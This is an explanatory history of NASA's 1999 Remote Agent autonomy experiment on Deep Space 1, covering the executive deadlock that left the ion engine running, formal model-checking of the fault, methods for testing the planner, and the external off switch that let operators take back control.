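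None of the accounts gives the time when the engine started or stopped, so it is unclear whether it ran for more than 12 hours in total. It was due to shut down by about 7 a.m. If it kept running until operators ended the experiment, it ran for at least nine hours too long, and for more than 12 hours in total unless thrusting began after 4:10 a.m. A timer set close to the limit would have stopped it sooner.

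Some extra thrust would not have endangered the probe. The limit was meant to protect its course, and the *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report* on the ion engine says navigators could recalculate the trajectory after a departure from the thrust profile with very little loss of performance. According to Rayman's entries for that week, the probe was still on course for the encounter on 29 July. The same stall could have been much more serious during an activity that tolerated less error.

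### Friday, 21 May: three more faults and a lost message

On Tuesday night the team wrote a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives, and tested it on the ground in about ten hours. It included thrusting, back-to-back planning and three simulated faults, one of which, a sensor failure, came from the original 12-hour scenario. The team proposed it at a project meeting on Wednesday. The project agreed to fly it but declined to install the team's fix for the deadlock.

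The second run began at 7:15 a.m. on Friday, according to NASA, and finished at about 1:30 p.m. It included three simulated faults, bringing the total to four with Monday's camera fault.

| Simulated fault | Day | What the Remote Agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Camera switch stuck on | Monday | Retried the switch, then made a new plan with the camera left on |
| Electronics unit not communicating | Friday | Reset the unit |
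| Faulty sensor | Friday | Attributed the problem to the sensor and not to the device it measured |
| Thruster valve stuck closed | Friday | Changed to an attitude control mode that did not need the thruster |

Livingstone's diagnosis of the thruster fault was useful even though it was incomplete. The valves had no individual sensors, so Livingstone inferred the fault from the error in the probe's orientation and its model of which way each thruster pushed. The team had designed the fault so that this evidence would point to a pair of valves but not show which one was stuck. Changing the control mode solved the problem in either case.

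The run went well until the Remote Agent began starting the ion engine. The engine carried out one of the preparatory commands correctly, but the confirming reading was lost somewhere between the flight software and the interface program that passed messages to the Remote Agent. Without confirmation, the executive stopped the startup procedure. Rayman reported that it continued with the rest of the plan and sent the engine no further commands. Thrusting was the only planned activity that did not happen.

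From then on, the Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was wrong. If the flight software had repeated its readings at regular intervals, the next one would have corrected the record. The team knew a lost message could cause this kind of error but had considered protection against it outside the scope of the experiment. The cause of the loss was still unknown when Bernard and colleagues wrote their report.

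In both the real fault and that morning's simulated sensor failure, the hardware was working but the information about it was bad. However, Livingstone's model included faulty switch and current sensors but not messages lost inside the software. The error was harmless because it only kept the engine off. Bernard and colleagues call this fortunate. Losing a reading from a device that was already running might have had worse results.

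### How much did "100% of objectives" require?

Both engineering papers state that the two runs together achieved 100% of the validation objectives. Most of the 13 objectives required the Remote Agent to demonstrate a particular ability. None required it to finish a scenario, operate for a minimum time or run without software faults, so the stall on Tuesday did not undo any objective it had already met. The stall also gave the team a practical use for the interface for low-level commands, which was one of the objectives.

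Rayman applied the same reasoning to the engine, explaining that Friday's missed thrusting did not matter for the objectives because the Remote Agent had already started the engine earlier in the week. It had, but by these accounts it never took the engine through a complete period of thrusting. In the first run it started the engine but did not command the shutdown, and in the second it did not get as far as thrusting.

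The percentages are also less precise than they look, because neither paper explains how the team calculated them or lists which objectives were counted on which day. If all 13 objectives had equal weight, 70% would be about nine. The papers also do not explain how the Remote Agent met one objective, which was for the executive to carry out plans made on the ground as well as on board. The 12-hour scenario would have tested this but never flew, and the papers describe only onboard planning during the flight.

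The project had planned a two-day run. The Remote Agent was active for about 35 hours over the week, but its executive had stalled by 7 a.m. on Tuesday, so the Remote Agent commanded the probe for no more than about 26 of those hours. In that time it handled every fault that the team had prepared for it. Neither of the two real faults was a hardware failure that Livingstone could diagnose, and people had to work out what had happened in both cases.

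These results are good evidence that onboard software could turn goals into workable plans and revise them after a hardware failure. They are much weaker evidence that the software was reliable, and the flight was too short to establish that anyway.

### The press account and the engineers' papers

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (7 June 1999) reports the most visible failure, which was that the software turned the engine on but failed to turn it off. It adds that the team paused the experiment with 70% of the objectives met, and that the bug had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. It does not mention that Friday's thrusting never happened or that a message went missing, though Rayman had told the public about both two weeks earlier.

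The article also gives the software more credit for the diagnosis than the papers do. It says the Remote Agent could diagnose its own problems and supplied all the clues to the bug. Nicola Muscettola, one of its developers, says in the article that the software provided a list of possible reasons. In the engineers' account, people studied the telemetry, sent queries through the executive and found the mistake in the code. The Remote Agent's detailed reporting helped them, but Livingstone's model covered only hardware, so Livingstone could not diagnose a fault in the executive's own program.

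Pandu Nayak, the deputy manager of development, told JPL that without onboard planning the ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan. The papers support the claim that the new scenario came together quickly, although engineers still spent a night designing and testing it. The papers also suggest that the goals were hard to write. Bernard and colleagues call constructing a mission profile a "black art" that only one or two team members could perform.

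On the first day of the flight, 17 May, JPL's press release *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* simplified the goals. It gave "Find your position, and fire your ion engine whenever practical" as an example, leaving out the 12-hour limit.

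## Why did the executive deadlock, and could the fault have been found earlier?

The executive deadlocked on 18 May 1999 because two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was a mistake in a few lines of the code that carried out plans. The goals, the domain model and the plan did not contribute to it. Two years earlier, researchers at Ames had found the same kind of mistake in another part of the executive.

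The executive's tasks shared a single processor. The Lisp runtime ran one task briefly, suspended it and ran another, and programmers could not predict exactly where each interruption would fall. This allowed race conditions, which are faults that appear only when the steps of different tasks run in an unlucky order. Programmers prevent them with a critical section, a stretch of code during which no other task can run a conflicting step, but the flight code was missing one that it needed.

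### How a signal went missing

The tasks coordinated through events. A task that waited for an event stopped running, or "slept", until another task signalled that event. A signal woke only the tasks that were already asleep, so a task that was busy at the time would miss it. To prevent this, each event had a counter that went up by one with every signal. Before waiting, a task compared the counter with the value it had last stored. If the counter had changed, the task skipped the wait and handled the new event immediately.

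Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, print the faulty loop with the names of the events removed for confidentiality. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
repeat forever:
    if my_count == event1.count:    (1) nothing new?
        wait for event1             (2) sleep until the next signal
    my_count = event1.count
    do the work
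    signal event2                   (3) wake the other task
```

The other task, B, depended on event2 and signalled event1. The paper does not print B's code, but the deadlock is easiest to follow if we assume B has the same loop as the first task, A, with the two events swapped. For example, A's stored value and the counter for event1 might both be 5 when B has nearly finished its work.

1. A compares the two numbers. They are equal, so its next step is to wait.
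2. Before A starts waiting, the runtime suspends it and lets B run.
3. B signals event1, and the counter goes up to 6. No task is asleep on event1 yet, so the signal wakes nothing.
4. B returns to the top of its loop, finds no new signal for event2 and goes to sleep.
5. The runtime resumes A exactly where it left off. A has already made its comparison and does not repeat it, so it goes to sleep waiting for event1.
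6. A cannot signal event2 until B signals event1, and B cannot signal event1 until A signals event2. Both sleep forever.

The counter protected A unless B signalled between A's comparison and its wait. If B had signalled before step 1, A would have compared 5 with 6 and skipped the wait. If B had signalled after A was asleep, the signal would have woken A.

The remedy is to put the comparison and the wait into one critical section, so that B can signal only before both steps or after both. The loop already handles those two cases correctly. The critical section has to end at the instant A falls asleep, since otherwise B could never send the signal that wakes it.

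Protecting each operation separately does not prevent the deadlock. The Ames researchers later rewrote the loop in Java, using a feature that prevents two tasks from waiting and signalling on the same event at the same time. The comparison was still outside that protection, and the deadlock still occurred.

### Two executive tasks, or the planner and the executive?

The published accounts differ on which programs were involved. Havelund and colleagues mention a "handshaking" exchange between a planner process and an executive process, which would make the deadlock a fault in the interface between two programs. Bernard and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues both describe a race between two threads, or concurrent tasks, inside the executive. JPL's June 1999 article refers only to two parts of the program exchanging information, which fits either account.

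The two-thread account is more credible because it comes from the team that debugged the software. The Ames researchers heard the handshake account by email before they saw any code, and their own summary of the flight, in the same paper, also places the fault in the executive. One of the two threads may have handled messages from the planner, which would explain the handshake account, but none of the accounts confirms this.

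### The 1997 study

In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development, the Automated Software Engineering group at Ames tried model checking on part of the executive. A model checker explores every state that a finite model of a program can reach, however the steps of its tasks interleave. Testing cannot do this even for small programs, because each test follows only one interleaving, and two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

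To find errors, the group studied the core of the Execution Support Language, about 3,000 lines of Lisp that managed tasks, events and property locks for the rest of the executive. Havelund and Visser recall in *Program Model Checking as a New Trend* that the group also considered theorem proving, which can establish that a program is correct, but expected it to take too long for a project of a couple of months.

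They chose SPIN, a model checker developed at Bell Labs. SPIN could not read Lisp, so two researchers spent six weeks writing a 500-line model of the program in PROMELA, SPIN's own language. They spent much of that time understanding the Lisp, which had no documentation and used many layers of macros (programmers' own extensions to the language). Translating it into a far less expressive language was also difficult. The model kept the operations on the table of property locks, left out most other details and included only a few tasks.

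After the model was complete, the researchers asked the executive's programmers what should always be true of it, and settled on two properties:

- Release: a task gives up all its locks before it ends.
- Abort: if a locked property stops being true on the spacecraft, every task that relies on it eventually ends, either by itself or because the executive aborts it.

The researchers checked the release property by adding a test at the end of each task in the model. They wrote the abort property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The formula is `[](property_broken -> <>tasks_informed)`, where `[]` means "always" and `<>` means "eventually". SPIN searches for a run of the model that violates the formula. If it finds one, it prints each step, so programmers can see how the error arises.

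Each search took half a second to 20 seconds and covered 3,000 to 200,000 states. The study found five errors. One broke the release property, three broke the abort property, and the fifth was an inefficiency that made the program run some code twice.

The release error could leave a lock in place permanently. If a property failed while a task was releasing its lock on it, the executive could interrupt the task before the release was complete. The programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but they had not protected the releasing code itself from interruption.

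One of the abort errors had the same form as the flight fault. It was in the daemon, a background task that checked the property locks against the executive's record of the spacecraft's state. The daemon went to sleep when everything matched and the event counters showed nothing new. SPIN found a run in which a locked property failed after the daemon had checked the counters but before it slept. The daemon then went to sleep without detecting the change, and the tasks that relied on the property kept running as if it still held.

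Here the missed signal would have left a failure undetected by the executive until the next change to the locks or the record woke the daemon, but it did not cause a deadlock. The researchers recommended putting the check and the wait into a critical section, which also fixes the flight fault.

The programmers confirmed that all the errors were present in the Lisp code. They told the researchers that testing would probably not have found them, and that one of them revealed a major flaw in the design. However, the researchers had simplified the program by informal judgement and could have left out code that contained other errors, so finding no errors would not have shown that the Lisp code was correct.

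### The weekend experiment of 1999

The group's main complaint about the 1997 study was that building the model by hand took so much work. To reduce that work, they developed Java PathFinder, a program that translates Java into PROMELA so that SPIN can check it. They chose Java because it was modern and popular and had concurrent tasks built in. The translator took eight months to develop. It checks for deadlocks by default, without users having to write any formulas.

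The group heard on Tuesday 18 May that something had gone wrong on Deep Space 1, and offered to help. By Friday morning the Remote Agent team had found the fault. They gave the group the executive's source code without saying where the fault was, and challenged it to see "how long it would take for formal methods to come up with it". The group gave itself until Monday, when the Remote Agent team was due back from JPL.

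The researchers divided into two teams. The first began reading the code on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious-looking lines, though it was not sure that they contained the fault. Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* puts the whole subsystem at 10,000 lines of Lisp. On Saturday afternoon the first team passed the extract to the second and explained its structure, but did not say which part it suspected.

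The second team spent most of its time working out what the code did. By Sunday morning it had a small Java model of the events and the two tasks, and Java PathFinder reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight. Reducing the suspect code to a model took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks for the much larger model of 1997.

The event counter could rise forever, which would have given SPIN infinitely many states to explore, so the team made it return to zero after every third signal. This kept the model small, but it could in principle have introduced a new error, because a task that missed exactly three signals would find the counter unchanged. The group later used a separate tool to replace the counters with true-or-false facts, such as whether a task's stored value equalled the event's current one. An automated checker ensured that this simplification was sound.

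The experiment was a fair test of speed but a weaker test of whether model checking could have found the fault unaided. The researchers knew the code contained a fault and had heard that it involved an exchange between two processes. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from the daemon they had studied in 1997, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that this greatly narrowed the search. People found the suspicious lines by reading the code, and the model checker then proved those lines could deadlock. The team also had to translate the Lisp into Java by hand, the kind of work Java PathFinder was meant to eliminate.

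The tools soon improved. Lowry reports that the amount of code one person could analyse in a day rose from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002. By then a second version of Java PathFinder ran compiled Java programs directly instead of translating them for SPIN, but neither version could read the Remote Agent's Lisp code.

### Why testing missed the fault

The fault did not appear in more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's flight system testbed. The roughly 3,000 ground runs that JPL reported after the flight also suggest that it was rare on Earth. If each run had carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of deadlock, the team would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The true chance on the ground was probably lower, yet the deadlock occurred within a day of the first start in space.

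Conditions on the probe probably made the unlucky order of steps more common than it was on the ground, though the deadlock could also have been bad luck. Havelund and colleagues point out that testers do not control the order in which tasks run, which is very sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running. Repeating a test on the same machine may produce much the same order each time, so 3,000 runs may not have covered many different orders. No published account identifies what was different in flight.

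Most of the formal tests also ran on machines that did not reproduce the probe's timing well. According to Bernard and colleagues, the team ran more than 300 tests for each of six software releases on its fastest real-time testbeds, which had a different processor from the probe's and could skip idle periods. It ran ten tests for each of two releases on one testbed with spare flight hardware, and two tests on another. The last two testbeds were in heavy demand and could not run faster than real time.

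The team reasonably relied on the simpler testbeds because the Remote Agent exchanged the same messages with the flight software on every machine, so a correct response to a failed switch on one should have been correct on the others. But the messages did not determine when the runtime would suspend a task, so a test on one machine might not show the order in which the executive's tasks would run on another.

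More hours on flight hardware might have exposed the fault, but nobody could have known how many would be enough. A test could have targeted it directly by forcing the runtime to switch tasks between the check and the wait, but someone would have had to suspect those two lines before writing it.

The choice of tests also mattered. The team designed the tests mainly to validate the domain models and expected them to exercise the underlying programs too, including the executive. Bernard and colleagues defend this as reasonable for code that has run unchanged for years with many different models, but accept that newer code had no such record. They recommend using formal methods on these programs before building the models for a mission. The work would be expensive, but several missions could share the cost because they would use the same programs.

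### Why the 1997 work did not prevent it

The researchers could not have found the faulty loop during the 1997 study, because programmers wrote it after the study ended. The researchers were also evaluating model checking as a technology, and had not been asked to check the whole executive or given the resources to do so. The Remote Agent qualified for flight through conventional testing.

Checking the later code would have been feasible but laborious. At the 1997 rate of 3,000 lines in 12 person-weeks, modelling the 10,000-line subsystem would have taken about 40 person-weeks, and someone would have had to update the model as the code changed. The programmers had known since 1997 that a check followed by an unprotected wait was dangerous, and a reviewer could have searched new code for that one pattern with much less work. The Ames researchers recognised it within days when they read the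 code in 1999. Knowing that the code had failed may have helped them, but a reviewer looking for that pattern would still have had a good chance of finding it.

Ron Garret, who designed the Execution Support Language when his name was Erann Gat, gives another explanation in CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*, a podcast interview from many years later. He says he designed the language so that programs written in it could not deadlock. A programmer working under him could not get the behaviour he needed from the language, so he called a lower-level Lisp function, which bypassed its protections. Garret blames himself for not explaining that this was forbidden.

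The published code offers some support for this. It reads the event counter as `esl::event-count`, and in Lisp the double colon gives access to parts of a package that its designer has not made available to outside code. Programmers sometimes use it where a single colon would do, so this is only a hint. If Garret is right, the programmer had rebuilt by hand, outside the language, the same check and wait that had already gone wrong inside it.

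Other parts of Garret's account conflict with documents from the time. He remembers a formal proof that the language's safety guarantees held. The only published formal analysis of the language, the 1997 study, did not attempt such a proof and found four concurrency errors in the language's own code. He also remembers the team unblocking the executive by sending it an event, after which it continued with the scenario. According to JPL's status report, published the day after the stall, operators halted the experiment. His explanation of how the faulty code was written is plausible, but it rests mainly on his memory.

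### What model checking left unexamined

Neither study examined goals or plans. The 1997 model left out the planner, the mission profile and the ion engine. SPIN checked properties concerning locks and interrupted tasks, which would have been the same however many hours of thrust the operators requested. The 1999 model was narrower still. It included events and two tasks, but not the work those tasks did for the spacecraft.

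The abort property was the one most closely related to the goals. The executive could maintain a goal's condition, such as a device being on, only if it noticed when the device turned off. Because of the daemon's error, the executive could have missed the change and failed to respond, even if the operator had stated a correct goal and the planner had made a correct plan. Finding the error in the 1997 study made it easier to rely on the executive to maintain the conditions a plan required.

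It could not show that those conditions were the right ones. With the critical section in place, the executive would not have deadlocked at that point and could have shut down the engine as planned. But it would also have carried out a plan with the wrong shutdown time. Engineers had to test the planner and its domain model to find that kind of error.

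## What did explicit goals and models add to testing?

Because the Remote Agent's goals and models were explicit, testers could generate tests by varying the goals and the spacecraft's starting state. They could also check finished plans automatically against the model and ask spacecraft engineers to review the rules as readable statements. These methods did not ensure that the planner would find a plan in time, and in early 1999 it often failed to do so.

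Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, note that a planner can fail either by returning an incorrect plan or by returning no plan within its time limit. A plan can also be incorrect because the model behind it is wrong, so the team had three separate things to establish:

- The plan satisfies the model: every activity in it obeys the declared rules.
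- The model matches the spacecraft: the rules are true, and no important rule is missing.
- The planner answers in time: it returns a plan before its limit runs out.

If the model gave the ion engine's power use as 1,416 watts instead of 2,416, a plan could satisfy the model and still leave the probe short of power. Even with the right figure, the planner might run out of time.

The team relied on tests, though it would have preferred to prove that the model always produced plans meeting the spacecraft's requirements. Smith and colleagues thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, meaning no procedure could settle every case.

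### Generating tests from goals

The tests varied 20 parameters. Some described the goals, such as the length of the orbit determination period, the number of asteroids to photograph and the thrust level. Others described the starting state, such as whether the camera was working and where the probe was pointing, or outside conditions, such as how long turns would take. The testers chose a few values for each parameter, guided mainly by a test engineer's intuition about which would cause trouble. These values still allowed about 30 billion combinations.

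The team therefore used pairwise testing, which covers every pair of values but not every larger combination. In an invented example, three parameters with two values each make eight combinations, and four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Camera | Probe points at | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Earth | Short |
| 2 | Off | Asteroid | Long |
| 3 | On | Earth | Long |
| 4 | On | Asteroid | Short |

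Test 3 would reveal a fault that occurs only when the camera is on and the turns are long, but none of the four tests would reveal one that also requires the probe to be pointing at an asteroid.

The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so the method saves more work as parameters are added. Smith and colleagues needed 126 tests to cover the pairs. Another 119 tests each changed a single value in a baseline that already produced a valid plan, so the changed value was the likely cause of any failure. A further 22 tested the planner's interfaces, for a total of 267. Other counts from the team range from about 200 to 289, perhaps because the set changed between releases.

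The single-change tests found 37 defects that produced incorrect plans, and the pairwise tests found only five more. Of the defects that stopped the planner from finding a plan, the single-change tests found 20 and the pairwise tests found another 12. Failures to find a plan apparently depended more often on a combination of conditions, so they were also more likely to require three or more conditions together, which pairwise tests could miss.

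Testers of conventional software already used pairwise testing. Explicit goals made it easier here because the model defined only eight types of goal, each with a few arguments, and a tester could change an argument without writing commands. But the testers still had to write the mission profiles by hand, and they concentrated on variations of the 12-hour and six-day profiles they expected to fly.

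A full round of testing took almost six work-weeks. Running the tests and automatic checks took about half a day, and updating and debugging the tests took about half of the total time. When developers changed a token's definition in the model, they often had to change the files containing the goals and starting states too. They reduced this work by having the mission manager fill in some new parameters automatically, which cut the number of parameter changes affecting the tests from 30 to 10.

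### Where the tests ran

The planner was easier to test than the executive because it worked like a batch program and hardly depended on the timing of the real-time software. The team could therefore run its main set of planner tests on ordinary UNIX workstations. It then ran 54 tests on the simpler real-time testbeds, partly to confirm that the planner gave the same results and was fast enough there.

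| Testbed | What it reproduced | Speed | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | The team's own simulators | 35 times real time | 269 planner tests for each release |
| Babybed and Radbed | The team's simulators on real-time computers; only Radbed had the flight type of processor | 7 times real time on Babybed | 54 planner tests, 110 Livingstone tests and 20 tests of the whole system |
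| Papabed | Flight-type computer with the project's official simulators | Real time | Six scenarios with faults or other unusual conditions |
| Hotbench and DS1 Testbed | Flight-type computers connected to spare flight hardware | Real time | The expected scenarios and a few safety tests |

Skipping idle periods did not help while the planner was searching. Bernard and colleagues report that the team managed only ten runs on the Hotbench in four weeks. Tests of the whole system were also slow to set up, because the team had no efficient tool for creating new scenarios. For example, to test a thruster failure during a turn, testers had to run a standard scenario for at least six hours to reach the first turn.

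### Checking a finished plan

Checking a plan is much easier than making one, because the checker does not have to search. Feather and Smith's *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes a program that loaded a finished plan into a database and compared it with the planner's model. The model's 48 compatibilities contained more than 200 constraints, counting each clause separately. The program translated these constraints into database queries automatically, so the testers could update the checker whenever the model changed. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes.

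One constraint applied to the schedule of thrusting. Every idle period had to start exactly when one thrust period ended and end exactly when another began. The checker treated these as two separate conditions, so that it could report which one a plan had broken. In logical notation, the condition on the end of an idle period is:

∀x [Idle(x) → ∃y (Thrust(y) ∧ meets(x, y))]

In words, for every idle period x there must be a thrust period y that starts at the moment x ends. The following invented plans show the results the checker could give for this condition:

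| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Thrust 08:00–12:00, idle 12:00–14:00, thrust 14:00–18:00 | Satisfied, with the 14:00 thrust period given as the reason |
| The same, but the second thrust period starts at 14:05 | Violated, because no thrust period starts at 14:00 |
| Thrust 08:00–18:00 | Trivially satisfied, because there is no idle period |
| Thrust 08:00–12:00, then idle until the plan ends at 18:00 | Satisfied so far, but the next plan must start with thrust |

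The planning experts had asked for more than a pass or fail result. Every plan could pass without testing a constraint if the plans satisfied it only trivially. The last row mattered because each plan covered only part of the mission, and the start of the next plan could still break the constraint.

The checker also compared its results with the planner's own record of which constraints had led to each activity, so it could detect a plan that was correct for the wrong reasons. This comparison helped Feather debug the checker too, since both should have identified the same constraints. He also put deliberate errors into good plans to see whether the checker would catch them. Most of the problems it reported during development came from his own misunderstandings of the planner's language, because real errors in the plans were rare.

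The checker could detect a bug in the planner if the bug produced a plan that broke a declared constraint. It could not detect a missing constraint, because it compared the plan with the same model the planner used. If the model lacked the rule against taking pictures while thrusting, both programs would allow a plan that did so. The checker also could not detect that an operator had entered 120 hours of thrust instead of the intended 12, since a plan for 120 hours could obey every constraint. It had nothing to check when the planner returned no plan.

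### What engineers could review

To find errors in the model itself, the testers needed a description of correct behaviour that did not come from the model. Smith and colleagues wrote a small set of requirements in logic, and spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of them. The checker tested each plan against the logical versions. If the requirements included the rule about pictures, the checker could find a violation even though the model lacked the rule. The method still depended on the engineers thinking of every important requirement, and on the English and logical versions meaning the same thing.

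Smith also used the checker to test cases where the planner's limited language had forced modellers to express one obvious requirement as several smaller constraints. The database language could often express the original requirement in a single query, and checking plans against that query could show whether the smaller constraints had the intended effect.

Bernard and colleagues point out that because the Remote Agent generated its plans from the declared rules, engineers could skip the error-prone step of translating system requirements into separate command-generating code. But a mistake in a rule also became more serious, because the planner could repeat it in every plan it made.

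Reading the rules one at a time could miss the difficult errors, because Bernard and colleagues found that these came from unexpected interactions between parts of the model. Sometimes the parts interacted badly because people had written them under conflicting, unstated assumptions. Separate teams had also modelled each device for the planner, the executive and Livingstone, so an engineer had to talk to three people to fully understand how the Remote Agent commanded the camera.

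Even a small change to the model required careful analysis and testing. Sometimes the team left the model alone and introduced a flight rule that people had to follow to avoid the problematic situation. This was often sensible so close to the flight, but it meant that the model no longer included every restriction on the spacecraft.

Model checking, which Ames researchers had already used on the executive, could help find interactions that a reader might miss. *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, by Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund, presents a translation of the planner's models for UPPAAL, a model checker that handles timing, and gives examples of properties engineers might want to verify.

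### Why the planner still failed late

In early 1999, integration work and other use outside the formal tests revealed new problems with the planner, leading to 22 change requests. Nayak and colleagues report that in the vast majority of cases the planner was working as designed but could not find a plan within its time limit because its search was "thrashing", or repeatedly trying alternatives that could not solve the problem.

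Thrashing was a risk because the planner always returned to its most recent choice first. In an invented example, it chooses a thrusting time that makes a valid plan impossible, then makes three more choices with five alternatives each. It may try all 125 combinations of the later choices before changing the thrusting time. With a few more such choices, the search can take hours.

The formal tests had missed the problem partly because they assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, while real turns could take over an hour. The mistake was in the tests, not the model, because the planner had to handle whatever durations the attitude control software supplied. Longer turns left less time for other activities and created search problems that the testers had not tried.

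The change from the six-day scenario to the two-day one also removed spare time between activities. In the longer scenario, the planner could usually fit a supporting activity into a gap without undoing earlier choices. Without the gaps, it had to backtrack, which its search method did poorly. The goals were of the same types and in much the same order, so someone reading the two profiles might not have expected the shorter one to be harder. Smith and colleagues say that the new profile exposed no new bugs, but later in the same paper they attribute new failures to find a plan to the compressed schedule, which agrees with Nayak and colleagues' account.

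Another failure depended on the combination of three continuous quantities: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next period for asteroid pictures, and the time needed to turn from the thrust heading to the first asteroid. The developers found it by chance during integration. An equation relating the three quantities could identify the dangerous cases, but the testers had chosen their values without one.

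In an invented version, the planner has trouble when the start-up and the turn together take almost exactly as long as the time left before the pictures, such as a 20-minute start-up and a 35-minute turn with 55 minutes left. Suppose the testers try start-up times of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, turns of 5, 20 and 60 minutes, and waits of one, two and four hours. They could run all 27 combinations and never get closer than ten minutes to the dangerous case. More combinations would not have helped without better-chosen values, and choosing those values required analyzing how the model's constraints interacted.

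By this stage the team was reluctant to change the software, because it had already been through several rounds of testing and there was little time to repeat them. The board that reviewed changes to the Remote Agent rejected six of the last ten requests. It often preferred to restrict the scenario so that a known fault would not appear in flight.

### Testing the times when replanning might start

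The team also had too little time to rebuild all the planner tests around the two-day scenario, so it concentrated on when a new plan might have to start. After a failure that the executive could not repair, the executive requested a plan starting at the current time plus an allowance for planning, typically one to four hours. The start time therefore depended on when the failure happened, which gave a two-day scenario 172,800 possible start times, one for each second.

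The team first designed the two-day scenario to avoid combinations of constraints known to cause trouble, no matter when replanning began. Because the goals were explicit, the team could adjust them to suit what the planner could solve, without changing its code.

The team then used its knowledge of the model to find the start times at which the plan's structure would change. For example, a plan starting before the asteroid pictures might need several turns, the pictures and then thrusting. A plan starting partway through the picture period might have time for fewer asteroids, and one starting after it might need only thrusting. Plans starting between two of these times would contain the same kinds of activity in the same arrangement and differ mainly in their exact times, so a few tests could stand for thousands of start times.

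The team identified 25 boundary times by hand and ran 88 tests with plans starting at, near or between them. That is about one test for every 2,000 possible start times, a reduction of slightly over three orders of magnitude, although Bernard and colleagues describe it as more than four. The team found two new bugs and learned that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of the possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days.

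That figure is better evidence than a count of passed tests because it estimates how often the planner would fail across the whole scenario. It depends on the team having found all the important boundaries. It also gives every second equal weight, although failures that force a new plan may be more likely at certain times, such as when a device switches on or off. The team wrote contingency procedures so that the experiment could continue if the planner failed.

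Explicit models contributed to this result because the team could work out the boundaries from the declared constraints. But the team used the method for only one scenario, and only after freezing the model and the planner's code. Smith and colleagues report that the planner showed no faults in flight, but that they had no objective measure of its reliability.

For future missions, the team proposed testing a much wider range of goals. Allowing up to three goals of each type would need about 140 parameters. Pairwise testing would then take 175 tests with three values per parameter, or 337 with five, not much more than they had already run. A harder problem was that many randomly combined goals would be impossible to achieve together. When the planner found no plan, testers would have to work out whether the planner or the goals were at fault, which is in general at least as hard as planning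 itself. Simple checks could remove some impossible combinations in advance, such as two goals that a single constraint makes incompatible. Bernard and colleagues wanted to give operators a graphical editor with similar checks, but still expected each new mission profile to need its own testing.

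## Why did the flight team hand over control?

Deep Space 1's flight team let the Remote Agent control the probe for a short, rehearsed experiment that a single command could end. There is little evidence that operators agreed because they could read its goals. Explicit goals did let the developers give the Remote Agent new work without changing code they had already tested.

### From flight software to a six-day experiment

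The Remote Agent was originally meant to run the whole mission. In 1995 a six-month, $500,000 prototype planned and carried out a simulated entry into orbit around Saturn. This won it a place on Deep Space 1, and its developers joined the flight software team that December. They spent another $4.5 million over the next 16 months. In March 1997 the project overhauled its software, basing it on the Mars Pathfinder lander's flight software, and cut the Remote Agent back to an experiment of at most six days. The experiment cost a further $3 million.

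Bernard and colleagues record the cutback without explaining it. Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, has explained it twice. In *Lisping at JPL*, Garret (2002) writes that the budget and schedule were impossibly tight and that the project needed a scapegoat once it overran both. He recalls that at a review with about 200 people present, someone asked the software integration engineer what one thing he would change. The engineer said he would get rid of Lisp, because getting programs in different languages to work together took most of his time. Garret doubts that this was the real reason, since the engineer had recently told him there were no Lisp problems he could help with. He adds that many of the difficulties came from a message server written in C, which crashed regularly. Removing Lisp did fix them, because the project no longer needed the server.

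In his later interview with CoRecursive, Garret put more of the blame on management. Four teams from three institutions had built the parts, and nobody was in charge of fitting them together. Early on, the component written in C crashed a couple of dozen times a day, and the team lost ten minutes each time, or about four hours a day. Garret also said he was too blunt and antagonised experienced spacecraft engineers.

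Garret calls his 2002 essay "highly biased", and it is misleading on at least one point. He writes that the team fixed the deadlock during the flight, but the fix never reached the probe. However, he describes slow integration and poor relations in both of his accounts, and Bernard and colleagues also describe early trouble between Lisp and C. None of these reasons concerns goals, so distrust of goals does not seem to have caused the cutback, though having readable goals did not prevent it.

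The cutback also made it easier to decide later to hand over control. Conventional software would now fly the probe for the rest of the mission, so the project had to trust the Remote Agent for only a few days.

### A switch outside the agent

The interface program that carried all the Remote Agent's messages was also its off switch. This manager program was written in C, belonged to the conventional flight software and was on board at launch. It handled three commands:

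- Start: decompress the Remote Agent's software and give it control.
- Stop: end the experiment normally.
- Abort: kill the Remote Agent if the manager detected something abnormal.

When the experiment ended for any reason, the manager first cut off all messages between the Remote Agent and the flight software, then stopped the Lisp program, so a faulty agent could not send more commands while shutting down. Nayak and colleagues call this way of stopping the agent "an important factor in convincing" the project that ground controllers could easily take the probe back. This is the most direct statement in either team paper about what persuaded the project.

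Ground controllers or the onboard fault protection could disable the Remote Agent with one command. The developers reasoned that it could therefore harm the probe in only two ways: by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by issuing a bad command before it was disabled. They tested the first case by having the Remote Agent run a script that used up those resources. To guard against the second, subsystem engineers reviewed traces of the commands issued in the expected scenarios, and software checked the traces against the flight rules.

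Livingstone's model also covered some power switches and data-bus devices that the Remote Agent did not command. If one of them failed in a way the experiment was not designed to handle, Livingstone could request an abort.

The switch worked only if someone or something detected a reason to use it. When the executive stalled on 18 May, fault protection did not end the experiment, because the probe was in no danger. People noticed that the engine had not shut down and left the Remote Agent running for about nine hours while they investigated.

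### What operators asked for

The 1995 prototype aimed at complete autonomy and had no proper interface for people on the ground. Pell and colleagues describe how the design changed once the developers began working with ground operators. The operators wanted to be able to:

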